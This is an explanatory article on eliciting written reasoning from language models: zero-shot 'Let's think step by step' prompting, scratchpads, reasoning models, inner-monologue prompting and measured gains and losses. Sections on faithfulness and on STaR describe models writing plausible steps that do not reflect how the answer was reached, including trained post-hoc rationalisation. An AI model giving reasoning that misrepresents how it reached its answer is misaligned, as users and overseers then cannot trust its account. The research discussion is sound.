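# Zero-shot and inner-monologue prompting: how they elicit reasoning from language models, and whether that reasoning is faithful

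## What does it mean to elicit reasoning from a language model?

A language model is a computer system that continues text. Eliciting reasoning from one means getting it to write out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Researchers usually call these steps a chain of thought. The plainer name "written reasoning" leaves open whether the steps record anything that should be called thinking. The practice matters because models often answer better this way, and because people tend to read the steps as an account of how the model reached its answer.

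In 2022 Kojima, Gu and colleagues illustrated their method in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* with a puzzle for GPT-3, a model OpenAI had introduced two years earlier. Of a juggler's 16 balls, half are golf balls, and half of those are blue. The model has to work out the number of blue golf balls. When GPT-3 had to give the number at once, it answered 8. When it wrote out the steps first, it correctly answered 4. The wrong answer, 8, is the total number of golf balls, which is the correct answer to the first half of the problem.

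### How a model produces text

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In their example, the model receives "So long and thanks for" and assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and less to other words. If the system picks "all", it adds that word to the text and runs again on the longer text, and "the" now has a probability of 0.77. The model generates all its text by repeating these steps. More precisely, it predicts tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For English, OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token.

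Each turn of the loop takes one forward pass, in which the network converts the text so far into lists of numbers, passes them through its layers in a fixed order, and produces a probability for every possible next token. GPT-3 has 96 layers and 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts (Brown, Mann et al., 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*). It uses the same 96 layers whether a question is easy or hard. A longer prompt adds a little computation, but the amount depends on the prompt's length, not the question's difficulty.

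So when GPT-3 must name the number of blue golf balls straight away, both halvings have to happen inside the pass that produces the answer. When it writes the steps, the work spreads over dozens of passes. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, put the loop in a formula:

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

Here $S_0$ is the user's text, $M$ is one run of the model, which yields one token, and $\oplus$ means "with this added at the end". As the formula shows, only the text carries over from one pass to the next. (Working systems also cache internal values to save time, but the model could recompute them all from the text.) Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add one word to a whiteboard between resets. Once "8 golf balls" is on the board, the person only has to read it and halve 8.

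The loop doesn't specify how the system picks a token from the list of probabilities. The simplest rule is greedy decoding, which *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) defines as always taking the most probable token. Sampling instead draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks less probable tokens, and a temperature of zero amounts to greedy decoding. Kojima and colleagues decoded greedily throughout, which makes their results for prompts without examples repeatable. Greedy decoding also hides how probable the other answers were. If the correct answer is 4, a model that put 51% on "8" and 49% on "4" would look just as wrong as one that put almost no probability on "4".

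### Prompts, with and without examples

A prompt is the text that a user gives a language model. Models tend to answer questions in prompts because, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, they are trained on a great deal of text in which answers follow questions. After "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?", "Charles" is a likely next word, and "Darwin" is likely after that. Later training on instructions and responses strengthens this tendency. A prompt elicits a behaviour instead of teaching it because it changes only the text that the model continues, not the model's parameters.

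Brown and colleagues established the terms for the main kinds of prompt. In zero-shot prompting, the model receives an instruction or a question without solved examples. In few-shot prompting, several solved examples come first. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100, as many as fit in GPT-3's 2,048-token context window. Kojima and colleagues put the juggler question to GPT-3 in four ways. When they included a solved example, it was about a man called Roger, who has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each.

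| Prompt | What GPT-3 received besides the question | Its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, direct answering | The opening words of an answer, up to where the number belongs | 8 |
| Few-shot, direct answering | Roger's problem with its bare answer, 11 | 8 |
| Few-shot chain of thought | Roger's problem with the working: 2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11 | 4 |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | "Let's think step by step" | 4 |

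Seeing a solved problem did not help by itself. Of GPT-3's four answers, only the two that came after written steps were right. This is a single puzzle chosen to illustrate a method, so it doesn't show how often the method works.

### Scratchpads and worked examples

The approach in the two rows with written steps goes back to 2020, when GPT-3 users began getting the model to write out worked steps through dialogue. Two lines of research then made the idea systematic, using models and tests that have long been surpassed.

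The earlier line of work trained models to show their working. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) argued that a model which must answer in one forward pass cannot spend more computation on a harder problem, so they let it write to a "scratchpad" first. They taught addition by writing out the school method as text. For 29 + 57, the model learned to write that 9 and 7 give 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2, 5 and the carried 1 give 8, and then the answer, 86. They trained models on sums of up to eight digits. Above a certain size, the models with a scratchpad learned to add, while those without one failed at every size. On sums of nine and ten digits, which were longer than any in the training data, the models without a scratchpad failed completely, while those with one did better the larger they were.

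The scratchpad also helped with evaluating polynomials, raising the accuracy of a model trained on the task from 31.8% to 50.7%. But when Nye and colleagues trained a model on a few hundred human-written Python programs and asked it to predict their output, it got 5% right with a scratchpad and 10% without.

The scratchpad overlaps with chain-of-thought prompting, although the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to supervised training and treats the two as separate techniques. Nye and colleagues also gave a 137-billion-parameter model four worked examples in the prompt, without training it on polynomials. This is essentially few-shot chain-of-thought prompting, and it raised accuracy from 8.8% to 20.1%.

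The name came from Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Their best-known result is on GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) commissioned from human writers for *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. In a typical problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people, who get 6 each. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Cobbe and colleagues judged that a bright middle school pupil should be able to solve them all, but language models of the time could not. Training on the steps already seemed to help, since a 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of the problems when Cobbe and colleagues trained it on full solutions and 5.2% when they trained it to give only the answer.

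Wei and colleagues did not change the model's parameters. They wrote eight problems with worked solutions, put these in the prompt, and let the model continue. On GSM8K, this raised the accuracy of PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 17.9% to about 57%. Only models with around 100 billion parameters or more improved. Smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. Accuracy rose very little on problems that needed a single step, and in some cases it fell. Kojima and colleagues then showed that much of the benefit remains when the worked examples are replaced with an instruction to think step by step.

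### Reasoning models

By September 2024, GSM8K was too easy to tell the best models apart, as OpenAI noted in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that introduced its model o1. The post also marked a change in what leads models to write out their reasoning. OpenAI had trained o1 by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's parameters to make rewarded outputs more probable. As a result, o1 writes a long chain of thought before it answers, even when the prompt doesn't ask for one. Models of this type are called reasoning models.

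OpenAI published few details of the training, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own procedure in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For an experimental version called R1-Zero, the researchers took a model that had learned only to continue text and gave it questions in mathematics, coding and logic. A short template told it to reason first and answer afterwards, with tags around each part. For every question they drew 16 responses and had a program check the final answers. A correct answer earned a reward, and so did keeping to the format. They then scored each response against the others in its group:

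$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$. Suppose that all 16 keep to the format and 4 of them are correct. Each correct response then scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes the correct responses more probable as wholes, reasoning included. No part of the reward depends on what the reasoning says. Over the course of training, accuracy on AIME 2024, a demanding American school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the responses grew steadily longer.

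The programmer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, described o1 and its siblings as a specialised extension of the "think step by step" trick. This is a fair description of what the models do, and R1-Zero's template is itself an instruction of that kind. But a prompted model relies on what its training taught it about how worked solutions look, whereas a reasoning model writes the kind of steps that led to rewarded answers during training. Those steps may not suit a human reader. For example, R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added example reasoning in a conversational style and a reward for sticking to one language, and accepted slightly worse performance.

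Users often cannot see the steps. OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning and showed a summary written by the model instead. According to OpenAI's current developer guide, a model may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per response, and these are still hidden. Developers can adjust a model's reasoning effort, but GPT-6.2 Astra does not accept "none" as a setting. They therefore cannot compare its answers to the same question with and without reasoning steps, as they could with GPT-3.

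### Two questions

GPT-3's correct answer of 4 to the juggler problem raises two questions. The first is why writing the steps helped. GPT-3 had the same parameters when it answered 8, so it already had whatever ability the right answer required. The steps may have helped by giving the model more forward passes, or by letting it write down the intermediate result, 8, and read it back. The instruction may also have merely steered the model towards the kind of text in which careful solutions, and therefore right answers, are common.

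The second question is whether the steps show how the model reached its answer. Wei and colleagues called a chain of thought an "interpretable window" into a model's behaviour, though they added that fully characterising the computation behind an answer remained an open question. They checked 50 correct answers that one model gave to GSM8K problems and found the reasoning sound in all but two. But a model can write sound reasoning and still reach its answer in some other way. The reasoning is faithful only if it correctly represents what produced the answer.

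Levy and colleagues illustrate the gap with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program that calculates each number from the earlier ones needs the first five to get 42, but a reader who sees only the list does not learn the rule. Levy and colleagues consider it settled that written reasoning is not a faithful explanation. GPT-3's few lines about golf balls cannot settle the question, because they would read the same whether the network computed 4 by halving the 8 it had just written or had already computed 4 before it started writing.

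## How does "Let's think step by step" work, and does it still help?

Kojima and colleagues used "Let's think step by step" as part of a procedure with two prompts and a parser, a small program that picks the final answer out of the model's text. On some tasks, changing the wording of the second prompt affected the scores more than having the model write out its steps.

### Two prompts and a parser

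The first prompt elicits the reasoning. Kojima and colleagues wrote "Q:" before the question and "A:" after it, then began the answer with "Let's think step by step", so GPT-3 had to continue from those words.

The second prompt gets the answer into a fixed form. It consists of the whole first prompt, everything the model wrote in reply, and a phrase that calls for the answer. For arithmetic this phrase was "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and for questions with five options it was "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is". In symbols:

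$$z = G(x \oplus t), \qquad y = G(x \oplus t \oplus z \oplus a)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $t$ is the trigger phrase, $z$ is the written reasoning, $a$ is the answer phrase, and $y$ is the text that should contain the answer. $G$ means letting the model write until it stops, and $\oplus$ joins texts end to end.

The parser then takes the first part of $y$ that fits the expected format. If the model writes "probably 375 and 376", the parser takes 375. On multiple-choice questions it takes the first capital letter. For direct answering, Kojima and colleagues left out $t$ and $z$ and put the answer phrase straight after the question.

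### What the phrase gained

The main experiments used text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. The table gives its accuracy in per cent on all 12 tasks. In the first two columns of figures, the answer phrase suits the task's format, as described above; in the last two, it is "The answer is".

| Task | Direct | With steps | Direct, "The answer is" | With steps, "The answer is" |
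|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | 17.7 | 78.7 | 22.7 | 79.3 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 10.4 | 40.7 | 12.5 | 40.5 |
| AQUA (algebra, five options) | 22.4 | 33.5 | 22.4 | 31.9 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 58.8 | 62.1 | 58.7 | 63.7 |
| SingleEq (easy arithmetic) | 74.6 | 78.0 | 78.7 | 78.7 |
| AddSub (easy arithmetic) | 72.2 | 69.6 | 77.0 | 74.7 |
| Last letters of four names | 0.2 | 57.6 | – | – |
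| Coin flips | 12.8 | 91.4 | 53.8 | 87.8 |
| Working out dates | 49.3 | 67.5 | 33.6 | 61.8 |
| Tracking three shuffled objects | 31.3 | 52.4 | 29.7 | 52.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.8 | 64.6 | 72.6 | 64.0 |
| StrategyQA | 12.7 | 54.8 | 54.3 | 52.3 |

The largest gains in arithmetic came on MultiArith and GSM8K, whose word problems take several operations, and these gains hardly depend on the answer phrase. Written reasoning made little difference on SingleEq and AddSub, whose problems don't need several steps. In the last-letter task, the model has to join the last letters of four names. GPT-3 almost never answered correctly without writing out the steps, but it got more than half right when it did.

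In the StrategyQA row, the apparent 42-point gain from steps occurs only with the tailored answer phrase. The questions in this set, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, have yes-or-no answers that depend on an unstated fact. With the tailored phrase, the steps seem to raise accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8%. But guessing would score about 50%, so 12.7% probably means that most of the direct answers were not a clear yes or no. With "The answer is", direct answering reached 54.3%, slightly more than the model scored with steps and the same phrase.

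The coin-flip task asks whether a coin is still heads up after four people have each either flipped it or left it alone. On this task, the same change of phrase cuts the gain from 79 points to 34, which is still large. On the date task, direct answering does worse with "The answer is", so the change makes the steps look more useful.

Kojima and colleagues did not claim a gain on either commonsense set, and on CommonsenseQA the steps lowered accuracy whichever answer phrase they used. One question asks where a well-used toy car is likely to be. Asked directly, the model correctly chose the child's room. When it wrote out steps, it reasoned that a toy car is likely to be in a child's room and that a child's room is likely to be in a house, so it chose the house. Each step is reasonable, but the expected answer is the most typical place, and chaining the steps led away from it. Kojima and colleagues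 took such cases as a sign that "Let's think step by step" improves commonsense reasoning in a way the scores don't capture. That reading is generous, because the model got questions wrong that it had answered correctly without the steps.

Kojima and colleagues tested 17 models, from 0.3 billion to 540 billion parameters, and found that the phrase's effect also depended on model size. Small models did not benefit from it on MultiArith or GSM8K. As models grew, accuracy with direct answers improved slowly or not at all, while accuracy with written steps rose steeply. The phrase raised PaLM 540B's accuracy from 25.5% to 66.1% on MultiArith and from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K.

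Text-davinci-002 still did better with eight worked examples than with the phrase, scoring 93.0% on MultiArith and 48.7% on GSM8K. But the examples have to suit the task. When Kojima and colleagues put worked CommonsenseQA examples before MultiArith problems, accuracy was only 27.0%. The phrase had the advantage that people could reuse it for each task without writing anything new.

### How much the wording matters

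Kojima and colleagues tried 16 phrases on MultiArith to see whether the exact wording mattered. The nine that encouraged reasoning all beat direct answering, which scored 17.7%. "Let's think step by step" came first with 78.7%. The single word "First," came second with 77.3%, although it isn't an instruction. Shortening the top phrase to "Let's think" lowered the score by 21 points, and the weakest of the nine, "The answer is after the proof", reached 45.7%.

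The other seven phrases were misleading or irrelevant, and accuracy with them was near or below that of direct answering. It was 15.5% with "Abrakadabra!", 18.8% with "Don't think. Just feel.", and lowest, at 9.3%, with "By using the fact that the earth is round,". The 18.7% accuracy with "Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer" is hard to interpret, because a model that followed this instruction perfectly would have scored zero.

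Kojima and colleagues also read a sample of the outputs to see how the method failed. In arithmetic, GPT-3 sometimes reached the correct answer, continued with unnecessary steps, and changed it to a wrong one. At other times it rephrased the question instead of reasoning. With worked examples in the prompt, it tended instead to fail when a single step combined three numbers, as in (3 + 2) × 4.

### Voting, planning and searching for better phrases

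Researchers soon found ways to get more out of prompted steps. The most effective of these left the prompt alone and changed the decoding. Greedy decoding produces a single chain of steps, and one slip can ruin it. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, instead sampled 40 responses to each question and took the most common final answer:

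$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{40} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

where $a_i$ is the final answer of response $i$, and $\mathbb{1}$ counts 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise. If 15 of the 40 responses end in 4, ten end in 8 and the rest are scattered, the method returns 4. It relies on correct solutions agreeing with each other more often than mistaken ones do. The steps themselves have no influence on the vote.

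On GSM8K, voting raised PaLM 540B's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4% with worked examples in the prompt. Kojima and colleagues found that it also raised PaLM's accuracy from 43.0% to 70.1% with only "Let's think step by step" and no examples. Weighting each vote by the response's length-adjusted probability under the model made almost no difference to the result with worked examples (74.1%). The model assigned about the same probability to its right and wrong solutions. Voting takes 40 responses for each question, and it works only where answers can match exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice options.

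In *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3 got 46 of 100 GSM8K problems wrong when prompted with "Let's think step by step". It misunderstood the problem in 27 cases, left out a step in 12, and miscalculated in 7. They replaced the phrase with an instruction to understand the problem, devise a plan, and then carry it out step by step. A longer version also told the model to extract the relevant variables and pay attention to calculation.

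With text-davinci-003, a later version of GPT-3, average accuracy over six arithmetic sets was 70.4% with the original phrase, 72.9% with the plan and 76.7% with the longer instruction. On GSM8K, the longer instruction gained only 2.9 points over the original phrase. It was meant to reduce missing steps and miscalculation, but most of the errors in the sample were misunderstandings.

In *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, Zhou and colleagues (2022) automated the search for wording. They first had a model answer questions with "Let's think step by step" and discarded the responses with wrong answers. They then searched for a phrase beginning with "Let's" that made the remaining responses as probable as possible. The best phrase they found began "Let's work this out in a step by step way" and went on to give the reason, which was to make sure of the right answer. Compared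 with the original phrase, it raised accuracy on MultiArith by 3.3 points, to 82.0%, and on GSM8K by 2.3 points, to 43.0%.

In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a language model to search for better instructions. In each round, they showed it the 20 best instructions so far, with their scores, and three sample problems. The model wrote eight new instructions, a second model tried them on about 260 GSM8K problems, and the cycle repeated. The table shows how well two Google models did on the GSM8K test set with some of the phrases.

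| Phrase | PaLM 2-L | text-bison |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 56.8% |
| "Let's solve the problem." | 60.8% | 59.1% |
| "Let's think step by step." | 71.8% | 64.4% |
| Zhou and colleagues' phrase | 58.8% | 65.6% |
| Best phrase from the search | 80.2% | 68.5% |

The best phrase for PaLM 2-L was "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step.", but "Break this down.", which doesn't mention breathing, did almost as well, with 79.9%. Small changes in wording could lower the score a lot. "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%, and "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", which combines it with Kojima's phrase, scored only 49.4%.

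Phrases that suited one model often failed on another. Zhou and colleagues' phrase beat the original on GPT-3 but scored 13 points below it on PaLM 2-L. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) repeated the search with smaller models. For LLaMA-2-70B, the search produced "The correlation is present", which scored 28.0% on GSM8K against 39.4% for "Let's think step by step". The same phrase beat the original by more than five points on LLaMA-2-7B. It is hard to draw a general lesson about wording from these results.

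The top row of the table is more informative. PaLM 2-L was trained only to continue text, and Kojima's phrase more than doubled its accuracy. Text-bison was also trained to follow instructions. With no phrase, it was much more accurate than PaLM 2-L, and Kojima's phrase added less than eight points.

### Which tasks benefit

Written reasoning steps help mainly on symbolic tasks, mathematics and logic. For *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) went through 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared written reasoning with direct answering, in 1,218 comparisons. The average gain from written reasoning was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as following an algorithm, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, average accuracy was 56.8% with steps and 56.1% without.

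They then ran 14 models on 20 datasets, mostly with prompts close to Kojima's, and found the same pattern. Gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a harder set of math problems. The prompts made little or no difference on most questions about commonsense, language understanding or reading comprehension. StrategyQA was an exception, where 10 of the 14 models improved consistently. Its questions are meant to break down into steps, and the newer models seem to have benefited from this, while text-davinci-002 did not.

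Sprague and colleagues found that the benefit of asking for steps was narrow, even within a single test. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, as much as 95% of the total gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. Because the sign may appear only in the response, users cannot always rely on it to decide in advance whether to ask for steps.

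Sprague and colleagues tested what the steps contribute in mathematics and logic by separating planning a solution from carrying it out. For GSM8K, a model wrote its plan as a short Python program, then either answered straight from the program, worked through it in writing, or handed it to a Python interpreter. Having a plan accounted for little of the gain on many of the datasets. Working through the plan in writing helped much more, and the interpreter usually did better still. They concluded that written reasoning is "a poor (but universal) approximation" to such tools. A calculator or logic solver is therefore the better choice where one applies, and the steps usually help little on questions where no such tool exists.

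Even the small average gain outside mathematics and logic may overstate how much written reasoning helps. Sprague and colleagues point out that writing steps takes more computation than answering directly, so a fair comparison would give the direct method the same amount of computation, for instance by combining the answers to several prompts.

### Tasks where written steps hurt

On some tasks, writing out steps makes models much less accurate. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, looked for such tasks in psychology. They tested models with and without written reasoning on six kinds of task that people do worse on when they put their thoughts into words.

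In one of them, the model sees 15 strings of letters that follow a hidden set of rules, and must decide whether a new string follows the same rules. The strings that break the rules differ from correct ones by a single letter. People can often sort such strings without being able to say how. Guessing would get 50% right. GPT-4o got 87.5% right when it answered directly and 64.4% when it wrote out its reasoning. Claude 3 Opus fell from 70.7% to 62.7% and Llama 3.1 70B from 65.9% to 57.1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only tested model that did not get worse.

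The reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7% on a sample of these problems, while GPT-4o scored 94.0% when it answered directly. Liu and colleagues could not switch off o1-preview's reasoning, so they had to compare two different models, and some of the gap may come from differences other than reasoning. GPT-4o's 23-point loss doesn't have this weakness because it was measured within a single model.

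Two other tasks gave similar results. In the first, models had to recognise a face among several that all fitted the same verbal description, and all six models tested did worse with written reasoning. In the second, models had to learn labels that mostly followed a rule but had exceptions, and those that reasoned in writing needed up to 331% more passes through the material. On the remaining three kinds of task, models did not consistently follow the human pattern. For example, people who try to explain how two inconsistent statements could both be true become worse at noticing the contradiction, but models generally got better at it with written steps. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because models know formal logic and most people in such experiments do not. The effect of deliberation on people is therefore a rough guide at best to where written steps will harm a model's performance.

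Later work has found losses in newer models too. Many of these have a thinking mode, in which the model writes long reasoning before its answer. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), a test of operations on individual characters, Qwen3.6-27B was given one solved example and scored 0.899 with thinking mode off and 0.819 with it on. The mode made no difference for Gemma4-31B. The researchers suspect that long reasoning makes the answer's format less consistent on tasks the model has nearly mastered. If so, part of the loss comes from how the model formats its answer rather than from worse reasoning.

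*Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) reports that for models that take both images and text, step-by-step reasoning helps little or even hurts when the task is mainly to perceive the picture. This fits the result with faces. In *BrainBench* (2026), a set of commonsense puzzles, extended thinking helped with questions about what a speaker really means but hurt on some trick questions about physics or the scope of a phrase. On those, the model sometimes started with the right answer and then abandoned it after further reasoning, much as with the toy car.

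Reasoning can also be too long. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy often rises with the length of the reasoning up to a point and then falls. On trivial problems, reasoning models may write tens or hundreds of times as much as ordinary models for a marginal gain. A link between long reasoning and wrong answers doesn't show on its own that length causes errors, because hard questions tend to produce both. But *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), which tests reasoning models on what other people know or believe, found that limiting the number of thinking tokens reduced failures, so at least some of the harm in those tests came from the length itself.

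### From prompting to training

Because prompted steps often lead to right answers, researchers could use them as training data. In *STaR*, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, Zelikman and colleagues (2022) had a model write reasoning and an answer for many questions, kept the responses whose answers were correct, trained the model on them, and repeated the cycle. Zhou and colleagues borrowed this filtering step, but used the correct responses only to choose a better phrase for the prompt.

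*STaR*'s training method bears on whether the resulting steps are faithful. When the model got a question wrong, Zelikman and colleagues told it the correct answer and had it write reasoning that led there. They then trained on this text as if the model had produced it without the hint. Such reasoning is post-hoc rationalisation, because it justifies an answer the model already had. Training on it may well improve accuracy, but it also gives the model practice in writing convincing steps towards an answer it didn't reach through those steps.

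*Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman et al., 2024) extended the idea from questions to ordinary text. It trained a model to generate short hidden passages of reasoning while processing text, favouring passages that made the following text easier to predict. OpenAI and DeepSeek then used large-scale reinforcement learning to train o1 and R1 (see the previous section).

By 2024, ordinary chat models such as ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 also wrote out steps by default when given a reasoning problem, as Sprague and colleagues note. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model released as a non-thinking version, on problems from the AIME 2024 competition. With no instruction to reason, the model wrote an average of 9,932 tokens per response. When the researchers added a command that turns thinking off in related models, it wrote only slightly less, and its accuracy on these problems fell by 6.7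 points.

### What the phrase adds now

GPT-3 rarely wrote out reasoning steps unless prompted, so testing the phrase "Let's think step by step" also tested whether writing steps helped. Newer models may write steps without the phrase, so these are now separate tests. Sprague and colleagues compared a step-by-step prompt with one that told models to answer immediately, which measures how much writing the steps helps. A user deciding whether to add the phrase needs a comparison between the same prompt with and without it, where the model is free to write steps either way.

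In *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models with and without "Let's think step by step". On GSM8K, the phrase raised GPT-4.1's score from 86.8% to 87.0% and GPT-4o's from 88.6% to 89.1%. Sprague and colleagues had found gains of up to 66.9 points on the same problems. The results are compatible if the newer models write out their working whether or not the prompt mentions it.

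Khan and colleagues' results on other tasks are less trustworthy. With the phrase, GPT-4.1's score fell from 80.3% to 67.7% on algebra questions, and Gemma3-12B's fell from 85.4% to 32.8% on OpenBookQA, a commonsense question set. Their parser generally took the first number or option letter that fitted the format. Kojima and colleagues' parser did the same, but they first used a second prompt to get the answer on its own. Khan and colleagues dropped that prompt, so a response that discusses option A before settling on option C could count as an A. These drops may therefore reflect the scoring more than the models' performance.

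Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about how much the phrase helps in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*. In models without built-in reasoning, asking for steps generally raised average accuracy a little, but it also made answers more variable, and the models sometimes failed on questions they otherwise got right. Reasoning models gained little or nothing. Both kinds of model took longer to respond and wrote more tokens, which users pay for.

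Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed measurements on recent models in *Thinking Inertia*. They tested six models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with thinking mode off, or at its lowest setting for Gemini. They used GPT-5.5 to judge whether the text before each answer contained a real inference, such as a calculation or the elimination of an option. Human annotators agreed with its judgments 98.8% of the time on average.

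Even with thinking off, the models wrote out an inference in 99.7% of their responses to mathematics problems, compared with 45.6% for multiple-choice questions and 5.2% for yes-or-no questions. The question's format itself has an effect. When Lei and colleagues rewrote the same numerical questions in different formats, Qwen3-32B wrote out an inference for 36.9% of them when it only had to confirm or reject a proposed answer, and for 90.1% when it had to produce the answer itself.

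When the prompt told the models to give the final answer without any reasoning, they still wrote out an inference on 62.0% of the mathematics problems. Accuracy on these problems fell by about 15 points in the models whose thinking mode was fully off.

Lei and colleagues also tried the instruction "Think step by step" with the thinking mode off. It led many of the models to write out their reasoning again, even on yes-or-no questions. The main exception was GPT-5.4, which mostly kept giving only the answer to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. So the instruction still changes what several recent models write, but mainly on questions that come with a set of possible answers. On mathematics, where Sprague and colleagues found the largest benefits from written steps, these models already write them almost every time.

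## What is inner-monologue prompting, and what has it achieved?

In inner-monologue prompting, a model talks itself through a task before or while it acts. Players of a text adventure game discovered the technique in July 2020, almost two years before Kojima and colleagues published the phrase "Let's think step by step". Since then, people have used the name for three different things: a fictional dialogue that gets a model to work through an arithmetic problem, a running log of what has just happened for a robot's planner to use, and private notes that a chatbot writes before each reply. These differ a good deal in how much the model's own words contribute.

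### A fictional character does arithmetic

AI Dungeon is an online game in which the player types what a character says or does and a language model writes what happens next. In the summer of 2020, its creator, Nick Walton, introduced a version called Dragon (Mind Matters, 2020), which ran on GPT-3 with some extra training on the game's data. OpenAI was still choosing who could use GPT-3 directly, but people without access could use it through the game.

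*NN Inner Monologue*, by the writer Gwern Branwen (2021), reports that the players found GPT-3 failed at most simple arithmetic, such as multiplication, when they asked for the answer. But they could get it to solve the same problems by writing a scene in which a character worked through them step by step. Branwen's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists the early posts. On the message board 4chan, players got answers to arithmetic problems from Holo, a wolf-girl from a Japanese animated series, and Lilly, a character in the video game *Katawa Shoujo*. The directory also lists a 17 July post about GPT-3 by a Twitter user called kleptid.

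GPT-3 continues text, and Branwen suggests that it seldom showed its working unprompted because people seldom do so in the text it learned from. In a fictional scene where one character asks another to explain a sum slowly, the working becomes the likely continuation. The dialogue also let the player interrupt after every line to ask what came next or point out a mistake.

Zachary Robertson, whose 2020 posts are also in the directory, tried a harder task: getting GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers by recursion, which means taking off the first number and adding it to the sum of the rest. He first asked for a two-step method. GPT-3 explained the first step badly but recovered when he questioned it further. He then ran two conversations, one to return the first number and the other to keep the running total. GPT-3 could do small additions but struggled with large ones. In the full run, Robertson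 had to ask again twice because GPT-3 gave no answer.

It is hard to judge from such accounts how well the method worked. Robertson said that he had almost quit several times before he found the right prompts. One reader who pasted his opening question into the game got back two steps that never added anything up (count the items, then find the one at the top of the list), followed by a suggestion to use a function called `recursive_sum()`. Another reader suspected that people would share examples in which the human had quietly done much of the work in the prompt, but thought that Robertson had done only a little of this. AI Dungeon also let players undo bad replies, which were then left out of the transcript. The model sometimes continued the story instead of the task. When one player tried to teach characters to balance parentheses, the characters would write an answer on a blackboard,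 and it would be declared correct in the narration.

The transcripts from 2020 show that GPT-3 could sometimes solve a sum it failed when asked directly, but they don't give a success rate. Branwen was interested in the successes themselves. He writes that output from a model "can show the presence of knowledge but not the absence".

The journalist Alex Reisner made a larger claim for the players in *How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI "Reasoning"*, published in *The Atlantic* in April 2026. He argued that AI companies say their chatbots can reason but are just copying the gamers' trick. The players did come before Nye and colleagues' scratchpad (2021) and the name "chain of thought" (2022), but the claim that the industry copied them is harder to defend. The directory itself includes a 2017 paper by Ling and colleagues on training a network to solve and explain algebra problems, so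 the idea of having a network write out its working predates GPT-3. And although R1-Zero's prompt told it to reason before answering, most of its improvement came from reinforcement learning, which AI Dungeon players could not have done.

### A running log for robots

*Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) used the name for a way of controlling robots. Earlier systems had a language model plan a series of actions on the assumption that every one would succeed, but real robots make mistakes, such as dropping things. Huang and colleagues compare their alternative to someone at a locked door who tries a key, notices that it doesn't fit, and tries another.

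Their robot begins with a library of skills, such as picking up an object, each with a short description in words. A person gives it an instruction. The language model, which also has a few worked examples in its prompt, writes the next action, and the robot carries it out. Then another program, or a person, writes down what happened. That line goes into the prompt, and the model continues from the longer text. In symbols:

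$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus a_k \oplus o_k$$

Here $S_k$ is the log so far, $a_k$ is the action the model writes after reading the log, $o_k$ is the feedback, and $\oplus$ again joins texts end to end. In ordinary written reasoning there is no $o_k$, so the model writes everything added to the log.

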